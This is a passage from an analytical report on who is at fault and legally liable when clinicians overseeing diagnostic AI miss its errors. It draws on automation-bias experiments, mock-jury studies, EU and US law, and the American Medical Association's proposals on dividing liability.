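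The hospital has a good defence for using the AI, because it cut the average risk of misdiagnosis from 20% to 4% and most patients would have had reason to agree to it beforehand. But this does not explain why nobody looked at a patient's film from last year. Deciding whether anyone was at fault means comparing what happened with what the hospital could reasonably have arranged. Suppose displaying earlier films next to the output would have helped clinicians catch 200 wrong outputs instead of 100, with no new errors. If the hospital knew this and did nothing, it is at fault for about 100 misdiagnoses, even though its system prevents far more than it causes.

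The defence also assumes that patients share the benefit. Suppose instead that all 500 wrong outputs occur in a group of 1,000 patients with scarred lungs. Clinicians alone would have misdiagnosed 200 of this group, but with the AI they misdiagnose 400. The hospital has doubled these patients' risk of misdiagnosis while helping everyone else, and patients with scarred lungs had no reason to agree to that.

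Like the lorry driver in Giubilini's example, the clinician owes each of the 300 an honest explanation and probably an apology, even if she is blameless. The hospital owes them prompt treatment. There is also a good moral case that it should compensate them without asking them to prove negligence, since they were harmed by a policy that helped 1,900 others. The developer should find out why the outputs were wrong and warn other hospitals.

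Unless the clinicians recorded their own readings before seeing the AI's output, nobody can tell these 300 patients apart from the 100 whom clinicians would have misdiagnosed anyway, so the hospital should treat all 400 alike.

### Dividing the fault

The clinician's share of the fault depends on what she knew and what she could do. Suppose the man with the missed cancer has scarred lungs, which the system reads badly, and that comparing his film with last year's would have taken two minutes and revealed the tumour. The table applies the epistemic and control conditions to everyone involved.

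| | Clinician warned, with time | Clinician warned, without time | Clinician not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Knew of the weakness and could have compared the films, so she bears much of the fault | Knew of the weakness but had little control; at fault if she could have given this patient priority or reported the problem and did not | Had control but no special reason for doubt; at fault if a careful doctor would have compared the films anyway |
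| Hospital | At fault if it knew that doctors were missing such errors despite the warning | Controlled the schedule and knew what the check required, so it bears most of the fault | At fault if it did not pass on a warning or never asked for test results |
| Developer | Disclosed the weakness; at fault if it could easily have stopped the system from giving results for such lungs | The same as when the clinician has time | Bears most of the fault if it hid the weakness or carelessly failed to test for it |

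A warned clinician may have forgotten the warning by the time she sees the film. Zimmerman thinks she is directly to blame only if she is consciously aware at that moment that she is doing wrong. His critics reply that people could then avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing. The critics seem right, but the hospital could also display the warning whenever a patient has scarred lungs, which would protect patients better than relying on the clinician's memory.

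Giving clinicians more time may not be enough either. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports concern that clinicians rely on AI too heavily when they are rushed or overworked. Yet the pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues did not abandon correct estimates more often under a time limit. A hospital that lengthens appointments should still measure whether its doctors catch more errors.

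Organisations can be culpably ignorant under both the argument for fault and the argument for excuse. A hospital that never asks how often its doctors catch wrong outputs has committed its own benighting act, a failure that makes it responsible for its later ignorance. One party's fault also does not necessarily reduce another's. A doctor who ignores a clear warning is just as careless when a manager was careless in buying the system.

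The two sides disagree most about the clinician who had both a warning and enough time. One side holds that she is at fault because she knew of the danger and could have avoided it. The other points out that, in the experiments, knowing about the danger often did not protect people from it. The strength of her excuse depends on what she failed to do. She has a good excuse if she compared the two films carefully but the AI's output influenced how she judged the shadow. Her excuse is much weaker if she never opened the earlier film, because even if trust in the AI made the comparison seem unnecessary, she could have made opening it routine.

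### Does a human overseer make patients safer?

In the example of 10,000 patients, the AI alone would make 500 errors and clinicians using it make 400, so their oversight protects 100 patients. That benefit would disappear if they also replaced just over 1% of the AI's correct diagnoses with wrong ones. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the assumption that putting a human "in the loop" automatically improves results, citing the same meta-analysis that Emanuel and colleagues use to argue for autonomous AI.

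An overseer may also do little more than approve what the AI proposes. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* warns that clinicians may remain formally responsible while deferring to AI in practice. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) say in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that reducing people to passive "button-clicking" encourages complacency.

If greater accountability made clinicians check more carefully, that would be a reason to name one person as responsible. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises the concern that clinicians may be less vigilant when many people share responsibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

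But telling people they are accountable does not reliably help. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights did not significantly change their performance. In a study of hiring decisions described by BrainFacts, reminding people that they were responsible for the final choice did not help, but showing them more detailed information about the candidates did. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports more encouraging results for people who perceived themselves as accountable. Feeling accountable is different from being told so, though, and people who feel accountable may be more careful to begin with.

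Some forms of accountability may even increase over-reliance. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) studied five radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, the first without AI. In the other three, the researchers supplied results that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of them wrong, and told the radiologists either that these results would stay on file or that they would not.

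| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Unnecessary follow-up when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results not kept | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when there will be a record of the disagreement. The evidence is thin, because only the difference in unnecessary follow-up was statistically significant, and it amounts to about two of 40 readings. The apparent benefit of drawing a box around the AI's finding is also uncertain, because the session with boxes always came last and the radiologists had seen the same films three times before. No box appeared on the cancers the AI missed, since it had classified those films as normal.

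Even so, hospitals should consider this possibility when they decide what to record. If the file will show only the AI's "abnormal" result and the doctor's disagreement, agreeing will feel safer to her. Also recording her own first reading and her reasons might make it easier for her to disagree, though this experiment did not test that.

A hospital could instead limit what the overseer can do, for example by preventing her from dismissing a suspected cancer without a second opinion. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on human oversight of systems such as drones, argues that such restrictions can make the system safer but weaken the link between the overseer's actions and the outcome, and that in extreme cases she becomes a scapegoat. A hospital that moves control away from the overseer therefore has a reason to move responsibility with it.

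A hospital could test whether its overseers protect patients by adding old cases with known wrong AI outputs to their practice sessions and counting how many they catch. If they catch only 20%, the hospital should change the display, the workload or the order in which they see the advice, and then test them again.

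## Whom do jurors, the law and the profession hold answerable?

If a clinician overseeing an AI misses its error, or overrules it when it was right, the patient may sue. In the United States, a jury of people without medical training usually then judges whether the clinician was careful enough. Few such cases have reached a verdict, so researchers have written hypothetical ones.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

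Michael Bernstein, whose 2023 experiment suggested that radiologists dislike contradicting an AI on the record, led a mock-jury study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The sample was 1,334 English-speaking US adults aged 18 to 89, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two malpractice suits participants read about. In one, a radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed, and in the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died.

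The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. The table gives the results for the brain bleed. One figure comes from *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), and the rest come from Brown University.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
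| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI had also missed it.

In the brain case, a correct AI finding raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points compared with no AI. When the AI was wrong along with the radiologist, the share was only about 6 points lower than with no AI, a difference that could be chance if the five groups were of similar size. The AI in the X-ray story also agreed with the doctor that pneumonia was likely, but that agreement probably wouldn't persuade many jurors to side with her.

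Counting a correct AI finding against the radiologist is partly reasonable, because the finding gave her a reason to look again and shows that the bleed was detectable, at least by software. But jurors see an unrepresentative selection of disagreements between radiologists and AI. In the earlier example, 2% of 1,000 patients have a disease and the system flags 116 patients, 98 of them wrongly. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 90 of the false alarms and 2 of the 18 real findings. She has disagreed with the AI 92 times and been right 90 times, but only the two patients whose disease she missed have any reason to sue. Each jury would therefore see a case in which she dismissed a correct finding.

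Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong could correct for this. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic, and have more sympathy for a doctor who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

That explanation fits cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed better than it fits the third row of the table. If an AI often misses bleeds, its agreement with the radiologist should be a weaker defence, yet jurors who learned the error rate became more lenient. They may have reasoned that a bleed missed by a usually reliable system must have been hard to see, which would make sense if the error rate was low. A lawyer defending a doctor would therefore want the AI to have a low miss rate if it agreed with the doctor and a high false-alarm rate if it disagreed.

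Bernstein worries that these reactions could also encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans mainly to protect themselves, which costs money and causes anxiety. Doctors are rarely sued for ordering a follow-up scan after a false alarm, but they can lose a lawsuit if they dismiss a correct finding. However, the penalty does not discourage the omission errors that Taib and colleagues found. A radiologist who looks less carefully because the AI marked nothing faced no more blame from these jurors than one who had no AI.

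Real juries may react differently, because they hear competing experts and lawyers' arguments about what the AI's result meant, and they discuss the case together.

### Reading the scan twice

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the same group then varied what the radiologist did. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

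In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Of the 142 participants who read this version, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other version, the radiologist read the scan without AI and then again with it, and 74 of 140 participants (52.9%) sided with the patient.

A missed bleed harms the patient just as much whether the radiologist looked once or twice, so the jurors seem to have judged the care the radiologist took as well as the result, much as Clifford did with the shipowner. But in the second version, the radiologist both looked twice and formed a view before seeing the AI's output. The paper acknowledges that the early view may have made the difference. If so, a radiologist might get the same protection by writing down a first impression.

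In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says the consequences of disagreeing with AI are so serious that radiologists have an incentive to agree with it. Patients then face extra scans and worry. Reading every image twice would reduce that incentive but use up some of the time AI saves. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading protects the radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

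### Advice that departs from standard care

Legal scholars have worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following an AI that recommends an unusual treatment, since the law tends to favour the usual one. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

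Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or a different one, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Ella came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table regroups their average ratings by the dose Ella received.

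| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Different dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Different dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.

In the American ratings, following the AI's recommendation added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.29 points whether or not the AI recommended it. The AI's recommendation therefore worked a little like a second standard of care. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, either choice met one standard but not the other, and participants rated the two choices about equally.

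Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from following AI. The evidence supports this for the simple case they tested, but their test for "equivalent" ratings was lenient. It allowed ratings to differ by up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among the US adults. Yet they treat a smaller difference as important, the 0.71-point penalty for rejecting the AI's standard advice. The average rating was also above the midpoint in every version, so even the doctor who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice did not seem plainly unreasonable.

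German physicians were more lenient than laypeople and gave nearly identical ratings to doctors who followed the AI, whichever dose it recommended. If court-appointed experts agree, a German doctor who follows an AI may face little legal risk, even when a patient would find the treatment surprising. But these physicians worked in academic hospitals and may not have had experience giving evidence.

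### Why people look to the doctor first

A 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum* by Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors discusses why physicians get so much of the blame. People see the human operator as controlling how the technology is used, so they shift more responsibility to her than the article considers fair, which creates a moral crumple zone. Bettelheim reports the article's finding that people consistently regarded physicians as more liable than AI vendors, the health systems that adopted the technology, or regulators. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Myers thinks AI could impose an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians, who have to know when to rely on it and when to override it.

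The mock-jury experiments cannot show how jurors would divide blame among these parties, because the patient in these stories sued only the doctor, and jurors had no way to blame the hospital or the developer.

Radiologists disagree about who should answer for a bad outcome from an AI system. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

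### The X-ray case in court

Suppose the man whose cancer the doctor treated as pneumonia sues everyone involved. To win a negligence claim in the United States or Germany, he generally has to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. A product liability claim concerns the product rather than anyone's conduct, so he would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect injured him.

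| Defendant | The patient's likely argument | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A competent doctor would have asked about weight loss and checked earlier films | Proving that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome |
| Hospital | It answers for its employee's negligence, and it bought the system without testing it on local patients | Courts have no settled standard for how a hospital should test AI |
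| Developer | The system was badly designed, or the developer failed to warn of its weaknesses | Showing that a wrong output was a defect, and that the doctor's decision doesn't break the link to the harm |

The doctor owed the patient a duty of care. Whether she breached it depends on what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. American jurors decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while a German court usually gives most weight to an expert it appointed. Tacconelli and colleagues note that both countries have moved away from asking only what doctors customarily do. So a doctor who just read the AI's percentage may not have a good defence even if most of her colleagues do the same. As AI becomes more accurate, a patient might also argue that a doctor was negligent for not using it.

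The claim can fail on causation even if the doctor was careless. Suppose 60% of patients with his cancer survive if treatment starts immediately, and 40% survive after a delay of several months. Of every 100 patients treated late, 60 die, and 20 of those would have lived with prompt treatment. If he died after late treatment, the chance that the delay killed him is therefore only one in three. His family would lose under the traditional rule, which requires them to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. Many American states soften this rule by allowing compensation for a lost chance of survival.

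The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. In many American hospitals, however, doctors are independent contractors, which makes the hospital's liability less straightforward. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance in choosing equipment. Here the patient would argue that it was negligent because its managers never asked whether the training images came from people like him. A court could find the hospital at fault for this even if the doctor was not.

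The claim against the developer is the least predictable. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, though they are becoming more willing. Even when a court does, one wrong output doesn't prove a defect, because even a well-designed system that is right 95% of the time will be wrong about some patients. The patient has a stronger argument if the developer knew, for example, that the system confused tumours with infections and didn't disclose it. A developer can normally meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is then responsible for using the information, but a vague sentence in a long manual may not be an adequate warning.

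Opacity also makes causation harder to prove. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes how hard it is to decide whether a missed finding was the fault of the doctor who relied on the system or of developers who tested it too little. The patient might need access to the training images, the error reports and the exact version of the software that analysed his X-ray.

Federal approval may protect some developers too. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims about its safety. Most AI imaging systems reach the market through a less demanding clearance process, which gives developers less protection.

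### Few cases to go by

Bettelheim reports that experts see few precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. This is partly because most malpractice cases settle out of court, as Penn State points out, and the rest take years.

In a 2023 wrongful death case that reached Alabama's supreme court, a patient's family sued over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Developers make such agreements with clinics, so patients cannot negotiate them and may never know they exist. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer could avoid liability by stating in the contract that doctors decide, even when doctors follow nearly every output in practice.

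*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of the law in the UK and Ireland, also found courts reluctant to hold developers liable. That may be changing in the US, where courts are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do, according to Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, and spoke to Axios. He was speaking about AI in general, which includes cases where no doctor decides whether to act on the system's output, such as when a chatbot misinforms a customer.

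### European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Diagnostic software like the X-ray system normally falls into this group.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to:

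- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 is unusual for a law in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it, and awareness did not protect the trained physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial. A developer could satisfy the wording with a warning that has little effect. Showing that doctors using the system catch a reasonable share of its errors would be better evidence of compliance.

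Under Article 26, the deployer, here the hospital, must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep automatic logs for at least six months. A doctor whom managers discourage from overriding the system lacks authority, and one with ten minutes per patient arguably lacks support. In either case, the hospital would have failed in its duty regardless of what the doctor did.

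Article 26 also requires deployers of some high-risk systems to tell people that AI is being used in decisions about them. These systems are on a separate list, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. A patient whose X-ray was read using AI may therefore have no right under the article to be told.

The AI Act, as adopted, applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties do not yet bind a hospital that uses the X-ray system in December 2026.

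The revised Product Liability Directive arrives sooner. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Several of its rules would have helped the man with the missed cancer:

| Rule | Effect in the X-ray case |
|---|---|
| Software, including AI, is a product | The developer cannot argue that product liability law doesn't apply |
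| Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence | The patient could ask for the system's test results and error reports |
| If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causation that the patient has shown to be likely | He would not have to explain how the system produced the 85% |
| Another person's fault does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient | The developer could not avoid paying him by blaming the doctor |
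| Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract | A clause like the one in the Alabama case would not defeat his claim |

The developer can still rebut the presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The patient has to show a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a system that never misses a cancer. The patient would do better to show that the system failed on a recognisable group of patients, such as those with scarred lungs, and that nobody had been warned.

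The directive leaves negligence by doctors and hospitals to national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. European patients may therefore find it easier to sue the developer, while claims against the doctor and the hospital remain much as they were. The risk of being sued at least gives developers a reason to publish the error rates that doctors need.

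### American rules

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in healthcare only if it counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray system is a device. A language model that answers a doctor's written questions might be exempt.

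The exemption assumes that doctors who can check a system's reasons will check them. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues casts doubt on this, because the radiologists did not seem to check GPT-4's reasoning closely. A system may therefore avoid review partly because a doctor oversees it, although nobody has shown that this oversight works. According to Bettelheim's report on liability, the FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework.

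Another federal rule, issued by the Department of Health and Human Services in 2024, requires healthcare providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The American Medical Association objected in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* that the rule creates new liability for physicians who rely on such tools. The objection is strong for a doctor in a small practice, who cannot detect bias that shows up only across thousands of patients, but weak for a large hospital, which chose the tool and can compare its results between groups.

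States regulate medical practice and write most malpractice law. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients about the AI. California requires a disclaimer on messages from generative AI that give patients clinical information, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Both rules treat human review as the safeguard but do not specify how thorough it must be. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

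### What doctors want

In 2025 the American Medical Association, the largest US association of physicians, asked the federal government to limit physicians' liability for AI errors. At its annual meeting in June 2026, it adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool and require physician oversight wherever AI affects patient care.

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors'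 contracts. Such a clause requires one party to cover the other's losses, so a hospital might have to reimburse a developer for compensating a patient harmed by the developer's own software.

Dividing responsibility by control is sensible, and it still leaves the doctor with duties of her own.

Two weeks later the AMA went further. As Bettelheim reports, it called for federal and state laws to make developers and vendors liable, instead of physicians, when AI injures a patient although the physician used the product as intended. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would also be responsible if they required doctors to use a particular product and it led to a harmful error. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance.

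A good example in support of the AMA's position is a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results when the physician can't check what data it used. Another is a triage system that underestimates how sick a patient is before any doctor has seen him. In both cases the doctor lacks either knowledge or control, so a shield would protect her from blame she doesn't deserve.

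"As intended" is hard to define. If the manual requires doctors to verify every output, a doctor who trusted one without checking has arguably not used the product as intended, and the shield would protect almost nobody. If looking at the output and signing is enough, the shield would protect a doctor who never asked about the man's weight. A better law would protect doctors from liability for errors that a careful doctor could not have caught, and leave them liable for the history, the examination and the earlier film.

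Patients have reason to object if a state protects doctors first and leaves developers' contracts and insurance for later, because someone in the position of the Alabama family could then lose the claim against the doctor without gaining one against the company. The AMA wants both changes, but legislators might pass only one. From a patient's point of view, states should protect doctors only where another insured defendant has taken over the liability.

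AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. That position is reasonable for a tool that formats letters but harder to accept for a diagnostic system, because a developer can learn that its product fails on scarred lungs only if somebody follows up the patients. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, since flaws in opaque systems are hard to identify.

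Each group has some reason to ask another to carry more of the burden. Hospitals can compare a model's outputs with eventual diagnoses, but they cannot change the model and need its developer to correct any errors they find. The developer can correct an error for every hospital at once, but may not learn about it unless hospitals report it. If the law made developers liable but did not require hospitals to report errors, many patients would still come to harm before anyone repaired the model.

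### When no doctor reviews the case

These disputes mostly assume that a doctor makes the final decision, but Utah has begun to test letting AI make it. In January 2026 the state allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew certain prescriptions for chronic conditions, under a programme that relaxes some rules for experiments. At launch, physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the AI could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

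A review of 250 cases can reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If the physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include serious errors for 120 patients. So the later monitoring matters at least as much as the initial review, particularly for a drug whose risks change when a patient's kidneys fail or another doctor prescribes something new.

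Physicians raised such concerns at the AMA's June meeting. LaTasha Seliby Perkins of the American Academy of Family Physicians said that renewing prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression is more than an administrative task, according to a MedPage Today report that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. She is right that a renewal can be a chance to notice a side effect. But some doctors renew prescriptions without much thought, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment may come to harm. A fair comparison would measure the harm from both missed side effects and delayed renewals.

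Doctronic's insurance helps the patient by making clear who can pay. No doctor approves the renewal, so the company also cannot blame one. But insurance does not guarantee compensation, because the patient may still have to prove that the AI's decision fell below some standard, and courts have not settled that standard for software.

*Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes version 2.1 of the AI Clinical Services Act, a bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group. The bill would let states license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and receive a full one when its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The law would recognise a provider–patient relationship between the company and a patient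 who relied on its service. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 and did not pass them.

Creating that relationship is the best part of the bill. A company, unlike an AI, can take on a professional duty, so the patient would have someone who owed him care and could pay if that care failed. The licensing procedure is much weaker. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. An understaffed agency could therefore license a system it had never examined.

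The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician. *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains that the AMA's November policy separates tools that support care from the practice of medicine. The AMA's October guidance on more autonomous systems is less absolute. Bruce reports that it requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. The two positions are compatible if authority means permission to perform a defined task, such as renewing a prescription, for which a company or hospital remains responsible. Older AMA policy already held that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure against it.

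Comparing an AI with a reasonable doctor is also harder than the Cicero bill suggests. Suppose doctors wrongly renew 3% of prescriptions and an AI wrongly renews 1%. The AI easily meets the standard on average. But if it renews a blood thinner for a patient whose notes record a recent haemorrhage, it has made a mistake that almost any doctor would have avoided. Courts judge a doctor by the care she gave the patient who is suing, not by how her other patients fared. If they treated companies more leniently, a patient could lose his right to compensation because a machine replaced his doctor. A state could therefore license the system based on its average performance and still require the company to compensate a patient harmed by an error that a competent doctor would not have made.
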